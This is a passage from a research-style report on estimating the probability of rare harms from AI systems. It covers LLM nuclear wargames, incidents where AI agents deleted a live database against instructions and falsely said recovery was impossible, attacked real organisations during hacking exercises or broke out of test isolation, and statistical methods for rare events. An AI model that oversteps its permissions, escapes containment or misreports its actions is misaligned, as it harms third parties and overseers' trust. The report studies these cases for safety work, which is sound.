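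Payne (2026) also recorded forecasts in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

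In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, and 76% of the games reached the level of threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The 95% figure is less extreme than it sounds. Games averaged about 31 decisions, so a 9% chance of reaching that level at each decision would produce it if decisions were independent. The category also includes two options that are only threats, and Payne's counts include moves that the game's rules escalated by accident.

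*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models single questions, with no opponent. Across 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often when sentences were added that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

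### What the models predicted and wrote

Payne scored the models' forecasts of their opponents' moves on a scale where a limited nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points too low on average, Gemini's were 55 points too high, and Claude's were almost unbiased. Forecasts were at least 200 points too low 11% of the time for GPT-5.2, 8% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

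These errors are consistent with the first two explanations but don't distinguish between them. The models named a single move and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, so a model that missed a nuclear strike might have given it no chance or a 40% chance. The scoring also ignores some differences in severity at the top of the scale, because it counts any forecast within 50 points as exact. A model that predicts a final warning (950) is scored as exact even if the opponent starts an all-out nuclear war.

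In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini had considered a strategic strike, so the second explanation fits better than the first.

The models' written reasons more often fit the third explanation. In one game, Claude wrote that "any further escalation risks catastrophic outcomes", then ordered several nuclear strikes because backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked. In another, GPT-5.2 called nuclear use "extremely dangerous" but chose it because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* quotes Payne as saying that the models showed little horror despite reminders of the devastating implications.

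However, predictions of catastrophe sometimes came with restraint. When a briefing warned of an imminent enemy attack, Claude did not escalate at first, explaining that acting on flawed intelligence "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent".

### What the games rewarded

The rules gave the models reasons to accept nuclear war. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. According to one briefing, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A system with perfect foresight trying to win could have made many of the same moves.

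In 12 of the games, the side with more territory at a fixed deadline won, so retaliation after the last turn could not affect who won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without. This resembles the behaviour of a planner with a short horizon. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to the deadline.

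The models may also have recognised that they were playing a game. GPT-5.2 once wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", which sounds more like a player than a head of government. But the rules made territory decisive, so the phrase doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 thought the war was simulated. Payne reports no test of whether the models recognised the game, so this fourth explanation remains open.

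Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is a plausible case of the selection problem from the theory section, but they did not test it.

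Payne's accident rule sets known odds for a disaster by giving any move at or above the level of nuclear signalling a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, from one and three steps below. It had described the second move as "strictly limited to military targets". The published scenario briefings don't mention the odds of an accident, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 underestimated them.

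Claude never reached all-out war, and Payne describes this as a ceiling that it kept to. But Claude reached the level of threats against cities ten times, two steps below all-out war. If accidents happen 10% of the time and are equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three steps, each such threat has a 6.7% chance of ending in all-out war. Ten of them would lead to at least one all-out war about half of the time, so although Claude never chose all-out war, it avoided one partly by luck.

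### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), he had told the agent not to alter any code.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". The agent's claim is the only prediction in these accounts that anyone could check, and it was too pessimistic. The agent made it after the deletion, so it doesn't show what the agent predicted beforehand.

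When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reported, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These answers are poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession from the conversation alone.

Any of the four explanations could be right. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, which suggests that the two were easier to confuse before. If the agent mistook the live database for a disposable copy, that would be a version of the fourth explanation. If it knew that the database was live, it may have failed to predict the loss or given it too little weight. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem. The most useful thing it could include is a log of the agent's reasoning before the deletion.

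The OECD's entry describes "permanent data loss", which conflicts with Lemkin's account of the recovery. Researchers who used the entry to count irreversible harms would wrongly include this case.

### Real organisations mistaken for a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which three models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the exercises.

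One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model then accessed more of that company's infrastructure.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When outside systems began to install the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. The fourth explanation fits this case well, because the model correctly predicted that the action would be harmful in the real world but wrongly concluded that it was in a staged environment. The first explanation also applies to the security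 company, because the model didn't know the company existed.

The fourth explanation doesn't fully account for what Opus 4.7 did. In four runs, it broke into a real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it did not stop. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the company was part of the challenge, but reports such reasoning in only two of the runs. In the other two, the model may have recognised the harm and given it little weight.

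The third model, an internal research model, compromised one company's application and later noticed that the computer it had reached was unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped. Of the three incidents, this one gives the best evidence that a mistaken belief about the surroundings can largely explain a harmful action, because the model stopped once its belief changed. But the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison.

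A mistaken belief need not lead to harm if the agent allows for being wrong. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a sealed exercise. Attacking a real organisation would cause a loss of 1,000,000, and asking the organisers first would cause a loss of 50. The expected loss from attacking without asking is 10,000, so the agent should ask. Attacking without asking would make sense only if the agent were more than 99.995% sure. Since most exercises are probably sealed, the agent has to estimate accurately the small probability that a target is real.

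### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of isolation during tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

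The available statements are more about the models' aims than their predictions. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent pursuing a test result might not predict harm to Hugging Face, or might predict it and care only about the result.

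The fourth explanation is less convincing here than in Anthropic's cases. As Anthropic points out, the OpenAI models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas its own models used a connection that was already open. Having to break out should have been a sign to the OpenAI models that not everything outside was part of the test. But in a hacking exercise, an agent might also treat breaking out as part of the challenge.

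According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that it covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the two months before the breach.

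### Why incident counts don't give a rate

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days, by OpenAI and Anthropic, "do not establish an industry pattern". Calculating a rate of such incidents also requires the number of comparable actions, as it does for the Steam bug and the accidents in the reports that the video tests were based on. Few incident reports include that number.

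Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may never have come across a real target, so the rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real organisation when it has the opportunity. Four of the six harmful runs came from one exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic doesn't report how many times that exercise ran, so we can't tell whether the four break-ins were, for example, half of eight attempts or 1% of 400.

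Incidents can also go unnoticed. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but the company found them only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

Estimating the chance of harm from incident reports requires knowing how many risky commands were run and what share of the incidents were reported. Suppose users report five cases of a coding agent wiping a disk. If the agent ran 100,000 risky commands and users reported every case, the chance of harm per command was 1 in 20,000, exactly the break-even point for the backup. If it ran 10 million and users reported one case in ten, the chance was 1 in 200,000, and the backup was not worth making.

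Incident reports are also a biased sample of an agent's predictions. If an agent foresees a harm and stops in time, there is usually nothing to report. An agent that foresees 99% of harms may therefore appear in incident records only for the 1% it misses, so we can't use the records to estimate its risk recall.

### What reported reasoning can show

Reasoning recorded before an action is better evidence of a prediction than an explanation given afterwards, so Mythos 5's notes are more informative than the Replit agent's confession. Payne's models also wrote their assessments and forecasts before choosing a move, so those texts can't be excuses for a move already made.

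But reasoning can come before an action without causing it. A deadline in the prompt could make a model more likely to escalate and also lead it to write reasons that favour escalation. Payne found evidence on both sides. Claude explained why it stopped at threats against cities and kept to that limit, but in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its position was getting worse and did little about it. To test whether the written reasons matter, researchers would have to change them and see whether the action changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with their guardrail's explanations.

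Repeating a prompt can also show how much to trust a model's explanation from a single run. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and asked for a short reason with each answer. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in three runs and restraint in two, the reason it gives in any one run can't fully explain its choice. Most incidents happen only once, so investigators may have a single transcript and no way to know whether the model would have acted differently, or given another reason, on a second attempt.

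## Estimating probabilities too small to see by repeated sampling

A single transcript doesn't show how likely the agent's action was. Engineers with access to the model can estimate this by running it as many times as the budget allows and counting the harmful outcomes. For rare harms the count is usually zero, so researchers have adapted methods from fields such as finance and manufacturing that estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs than counting would need.

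### The model's probability and the world's

Most of these methods measure how often a model generates an outcome, not how often the outcome occurs in the world. If a terminal simulator puts the risk of the clean-up command ten times too low, even a perfect measurement of the simulator won't reveal the error. Engineers also need an estimate from outside the model, which can come from field records, real trials or a simulator they already have reason to trust.

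Most of the research concerns chatbots and agents, where the risk is how often the model itself behaves harmfully. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, a lower rate is better. But a world model that predicts catastrophes less often is better only if its rate is closer to the true rate. The methods still work on world models, though one of them, discussed below, would make them worse.

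### Direct sampling

The arithmetic for rollouts is the same as for the records in the theory section. If the model generates a harm in 1 of 10,000 rollouts on average, it takes about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once.

One sighting says little about the probability, though. If the model generates the harm with probability *p* in each of *n* independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true value, is

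√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Estimating a probability *p* with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/*p* rollouts, enough to see the outcome about 100 times. That is a million rollouts for a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 10¹¹ for a probability of 1 in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 10¹¹ figure. At one rollout per second, the first estimate would take 12 days and the second about 3,200 years.

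Rates estimated from small counts have wide confidence intervals. Ten sightings in 10,000 rollouts are compatible with a true rate of 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. A single sighting is compatible with anything from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000, a factor of about 220.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test with one answer per question can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five chat models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

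An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even when none of the answers is harmful. Any automatic checker of rollouts has the same problem. To estimate the probability of a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, the checker must wrongly flag far fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless ones, or the estimate will mostly reflect its errors.

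### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the harm is common. It then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of rollout *y* under the model we want to measure, and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from *N* samples of *q* is

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*yᵢ*) × *p*(*yᵢ*) / *q*(*yᵢ*)

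where *h* is 1 if the rollout contains the harm and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *p*/*q* is the sample's weight. A rollout that the proposal makes a thousand times too common counts for a thousandth.

Yang and colleagues split the error of this estimate into two parts. Let *r* be the share of the proposal's samples that contain the harm, and let *D* measure how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways in which the harm can happen. Then

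(relative standard error)² = (1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

In the ideal case, the proposal amplifies every harmful rollout by the same factor, so all the weights are equal and *D* is zero. If 10% of its samples contain the harm, the bracket equals 9, and 900 samples reduce the error to 10%. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, each harmful sample has a weight of 0.001. About 90 of the 900 samples contain the harm, so the estimate is 90 × 0.001 / 900, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling needs a million rollouts for the same precision.

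Real proposals are never this even, and they are dangerous when they miss part of the harmful region. Suppose the simulator gives a wiped disk a probability of 10 per 100,000, of which 2 come from an empty variable and 8 from a folder link that points to the wrong place. An engineer who thinks only of empty variables builds a proposal that generates them in 10% of samples and never generates the bad link. With 900 samples, the estimate is 2 per 100,000 with an apparent error of 10%, although the simulator's actual probability is five times higher. A backup becomes worthwhile at 5 per 100,000, so an engineer relying on this estimate would wrongly skip it.

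The proposal must give some probability to every harmful rollout that is possible under the model, but that isn't enough. If the proposal generates the bad link once in a million samples, each such sample has a weight of 80. A run of 900 samples then misses the link 99.9% of the time, and the estimate stays at 2 per 100,000. In the remaining 0.1% of runs, the estimate jumps to about 9%, nearly 900 times too high. The average over infinitely many runs is exactly right, but that doesn't make the estimate from a single run reliable.

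It is hard to tell from the samples alone whether they miss an entire way of reaching the harm. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, checks whether a few large weights dominate the estimate. But Yang and colleagues point out that it can look excellent even when the samples have this gap, because the missing rollouts have no weights to inspect.

### How well importance sampling has worked

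Angell and colleagues used altered copies of each chat model that give harmful answers more often. They chose among the copies by a criterion that favours low variance, and mixed in the original model so that no possible answer had zero probability. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 took about 500 samples.

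The comparison is weakest for the smallest probabilities. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the researchers left out requests where that happened. The remaining requests average 1.6 harmful answers each, so direct sampling overestimates their probability by more than half. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

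Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is more worrying for anyone who tests a model on one carefully written case. The researchers had another language model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Taking the worst one exaggerates the typical change. But a terminal simulator may be similarly sensitive to a folder's name or a comment in the script, and if it is, a single prompt isn't enough to estimate how likely it is to predict a wiped disk.

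Yang and colleagues wanted to test much rarer events and know their true probabilities. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The events were mostly simple ones, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in the next 50 tokens. For these events, they could calculate a reference value by adding up the probability that the model gives to the word coming next at each token, stopping when the word first appears. Every run contributes to the reference value, even if the word never appears. This gave reference values for events as rare as 1 in a billion, with errors of about 1%.

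The same shortcut works on a terminal simulator when the outcome depends on one token in a known place. For example, averaging the probability the simulator assigns to a nonzero exit code gives a better estimate of how often it predicts a failed command than counting the rollouts with a nonzero exit code. The shortcut doesn't help with a wiped disk, because the simulator can describe one in many ways and the exit code may be zero.

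On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained proposal distribution needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Training the proposal took another 38,400 samples per event, but even with all computation included, direct sampling required more than 800 times as much.

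The gains depend on how rare the event is and how many forms it can take. One test event, three words appearing in a given order, had a probability of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The proposal needed 256 samples and direct sampling needed 29,000, but direct sampling used less than half as much compute once training was counted. So for harms about this rare, in a simulator that takes little compute to run, direct sampling may be the better choice for a rough answer. The proposal reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when the word order was fixed, but only up to 196 when the three words could come in any order, because it then had to cover six orders.

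These results come from small models and artificial events, in which a model produces a harmless word. For a real harm, the training also needs a target signal. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Training could target the delete command, which every such case includes. Including harmless deletions in the signal does little damage, because the final check gives them a zero. If the signal leaves out some harmful cases, the problem in the folder link example recurs.

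### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Another approach reaches the harm in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with ordinary random inputs, keep the worst 10% by some measure of severity, generate more inputs like those, keep the worst 10% again, and so on. The probability of the final event is the product of the stages:

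*p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × … × (share of the last set that reaches the event)

A probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four successive steps, each of which has a 10% probability and is easy to estimate.

Eshra and colleagues tested this method on twelve language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The behaviours studied were overlong answers and, for the ten open models, endless repetition. Because the inputs were strings of tokens produced from random numbers, unlike what people type, they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

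Splitting works only if severity comes in degrees. An answer can be somewhat too long, but a script that wipes the disk when a variable isn't properly set has no intermediate outcomes. Traffic collisions are better candidates, because distance measures how close a near-collision came to a crash. A video generator starts from random noise, so splitting could in principle be applied to that noise to estimate how often the model generates crashes, rather than only search for them as StressDream does. Eshra and colleagues did not try this.

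### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Sampling methods have to produce the harm at some point. Extrapolation tries to predict it from cases that came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of 90,000 queries would be, given only a few hundred. Each query has its own probability *p* of producing a harmful output, and they convert it into a score:

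*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and similar events, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then far enough into the tail

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For a terminal simulator, the queries would be command histories. Suppose that in 1 history in 100 the probability of a wiped disk is at least 1 in 10,000, and in 1 history in 1,000 it is at least 1 in 1,000. Between the two, −ln *p* drops by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it drops by another quarter with each further factor of ten. For 1 history in 100,000 it would be 3.9, a probability of 2%. One could thus predict from a test on 1,000 histories that a much larger set contains a history with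 a far higher risk than any in the test.

Across evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These errors make it risky to treat the forecast as a guarantee, though it is still useful as a warning.

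The forecast also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that even this isn't sufficient. If a rare kind of input is missing from a small test set but present in a large deployment, the line describes only the common kinds. For example, if STEAMROOT is set correctly in every test history, the results may form a neat line, but it gives no information about histories where the variable is empty. Schwarzer and Niekum also found this problem in real conversations. When they used user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

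Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the worst cases in the deployment set. The model could become more predictable by becoming riskier, so the main version of the method applies a correction only if it would lower a risk score. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by nearly 8. In a grid world with traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from simply training the agent to do better.

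This makes sense for an agent, whose risk the developer is free to change, but it would ruin a world model. In the password game, training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A simulator whose disaster probabilities were lowered this way would be easy to forecast but would predict almost no disasters. The gentler version of the method, which limits how far the model changes, has the same flaw in principle, because it pulls the tail towards a straight line and the real risks may not lie on one.

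### Estimating a harm without producing it

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a different kind of extrapolation, based on the network's internal activations. They used three small models with one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

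The more sophisticated extrapolation splits the network's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 1,000 runs yield a million combinations. Some of these may produce the token even if none of the real runs did. However, the two parts may not be independent. Suppose 1 script in 100 can leave a variable empty and 1 in 100 lacks a check for it. If these faults were independent, 1 script in 10,000 would have both. But the same careless author may cause both, so the true share could be as high as 1 in 100.

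Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods did better than direct sampling. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, so the ranking may not hold for natural text or for larger models.

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has continued to look for estimates that don't depend on finding a bad input. Importance sampling does depend on finding one, so it fails for a harm that the search never reaches. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that raises an alarm only if an action is extreme in 20 respects at once. If each occurs 1% of the time, the chance of all 20 is 1% when they always occur together, but 10⁻⁴⁰ when they are independent, which is too small ever to see in a sample. Estimating that chance therefore requires understanding how the parts of the network are related.

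The proposed method models the distribution of the network's internal values layer by layer, from the input to the alarm. The centre acknowledges that its experiments had not outperformed importance sampling, and that standard measures of fit, such as log-loss, may barely improve when the method models a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. The method is still being researched, so developers who need an estimate now have to use sampling.

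### Searching for failures

A developer may first want to know where a world model goes wrong. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a search method called BasinLens directly on world models rather than on chatbots. In the main test, an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target. The researchers listed 12,016 valid starting positions and scored a position by how far the model's prediction was from the simulator's result, averaged over the worst four of eight runs.

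BasinLens chooses new starts to test in two ways. It uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick starts anywhere in the list that might be bad, and it runs a local search that changes one coordinate at a time in the worst starts already found. With 64 queries, 54.7% of its runs found a start above a fixed error threshold, compared with 40.6% for a standard method that uses only the statistical model and 10.9% for random search. Each method had 64 runs, so the lead over random search is clear, but the lead over the standard method could be chance (*p* = 0.061).

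A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will pick some flukes, so the researchers tested the selected starts again with new random seeds. In a smaller list of starts, the 24 selected ones had a modestly higher average error on the new seeds than the default start (1.311 compared with 1.186). In another list, the researchers tested the neighbours of the worst starts, each one step away in a single coordinate. Their average error was 1.252, more than twice the 0.546 for neighbours of random starts, so the failures cover small regions rather than isolated points.

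The standard method matched BasinLens when only one factor varied, and on Atari games either random search or the standard method beat it. The large prediction errors BasinLens finds may be real accidents the model failed to predict or predicted accidents that didn't happen.

A hit rate of 54.7% describes the search, not the frequency of failure. Random search comes closer to measuring that frequency, because its hit rate implies that about 0.2% of the list, or some 20 starts, lie above the threshold. But the researchers drew up the list, and in real use those 20 starts might make up half of all situations or never occur. Shi and colleagues state that their lists don't estimate how common failures are. Hostile testing of chatbots doesn't estimate this either, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the general distinction between finding a failure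 and estimating its probability.

Search is most useful for preparing an estimate. The engineer who built a proposal from empty variables alone would have done better if a search had first found the folder link.

### A test plan for one command

The clean-up command shows how these pieces fit together. The aim is to find out whether a terminal simulator assigns the right probability to a wiped disk, and whether a planner using it makes a backup when it should. The figures below are invented, except those calculated from the others.

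The outcome must be defined so that a program can check for it without judgement. Here it is the loss of at least one file outside the Steam folder, which can be detected by comparing file lists from before and after. In the real case everything seemed fine after a restart, so the simulation has to continue past the restart and predict both the screen and the file list at that point. The plan must also specify the simulator's input, which here is the script and the earlier commands. These don't show whether STEAMROOT is empty.

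To estimate the reference frequency without ruining users' disks, engineers can count how often the trigger occurs. With the users' consent, they add a line to the script that records whether the variable is empty just before the deletion, and they use the guarded version of the deletion. If 100 of 1,000,000 machines report an empty variable, the estimate is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 12.2. The engineers then run the unguarded command with an empty variable in 300 disposable virtual machines. If all 300 lose files, the chance of harm given the trigger is at least 99%, so the harm is practically as common as the trigger. The virtual machines should resemble the users' computers, and each real machine should count once, because repeated starts of one faulty installation aren't independent.

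Before anyone spends money on a small probability, a cheap paired test can show whether the simulator understands the command. It takes three cases that differ in one detail, with 100 rollouts of each:

- An earlier line printed the variable as blank, and the script runs the bare command. Nearly all rollouts should show lost files.
- The earlier line printed the normal folder, and the script runs the same command. Only the Steam folder should be empty.
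- The variable is blank, but the script uses the guarded version. The command should stop with an error and delete nothing.

A simulator that predicts success in all three has the fault found in the robot tests, and one that predicts disaster in all three is no better. There is no point in measuring the tail of either.

The engineers then search for histories where the simulator's prediction and the virtual machine disagree, varying the folder layout, the shell, the earlier commands and the wording of comments. They repeat the worst cases with new seeds. This produces a list of ways to lose files, such as the empty variable and the misdirected link, and of wording changes that shift the prediction when they shouldn't. If the list contains a trigger that the harmless line didn't record, the reference count has to include it too. The engineers leave all of these cases out of the frequency estimate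 because they searched for them deliberately.

The histories used for the estimate should be a random sample from the machines that supplied the reference. A million rollouts would give an error of 10%, but fewer can be enough, because the decision depends only on whether the simulator's probability is above or below the break-even point of 5 per 100,000. If 200,000 rollouts contain 20 with lost files, the estimate is 10 per 100,000 and the interval runs from 6.1 to 15.4, entirely above the break-even point.

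Importance sampling could give a narrower interval with less compute if its proposal covers every item on the list. We can then check for missing items with a moderate number of direct rollouts. Suppose importance sampling gives an estimate of 2 per 100,000. In 60,000 direct rollouts, we would expect 1.2 with lost files, and the probability of six or more would be only about 0.15%. If there are six, the proposal has probably missed something, and the engineers should look at those six rollouts to find it.

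The comparison with the reference and with the break-even point can come out in several ways.

| Simulator's probability per 100,000, with 95% interval | Compared with the reference (8.1 to 12.2) | Choice it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (6.1 to 15.4) | Compatible | Backup, correctly |
| 2 (1.6 to 2.4) | About five times too low | Bare command, wrongly |
| 5 (3.2 to 7.4) | About half the true value | Unclear without more rollouts |
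| 100 (81 to 122) | Ten times too high | Backup, correctly, but also for commands that don't need one |

Even the first result doesn't show that the planner will make the backup, because a planner that averages eight rollouts almost never samples a harm this rare. The engineers therefore finish by running the whole system on a few hundred of the sampled histories and counting how often it chooses the backup. They then repeat the run with the lost-file outcome removed from the simulator and its probability given to the clean outcome. If the planner makes the same choices both times, it isn't using the prediction, and a better simulator won't help. The planner needs the exact probability, many more rollouts, or its own proposal distribution that samples the harm more often.

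The plan depends on a trigger that people can count without causing the harm. Some other cases have one. For example, a camera at a junction can record how often a pedestrian is hidden from a turning car, without any car having to accelerate. But if nobody has identified the trigger for a harm, the engineers can't count it in advance and have to rely on the search.
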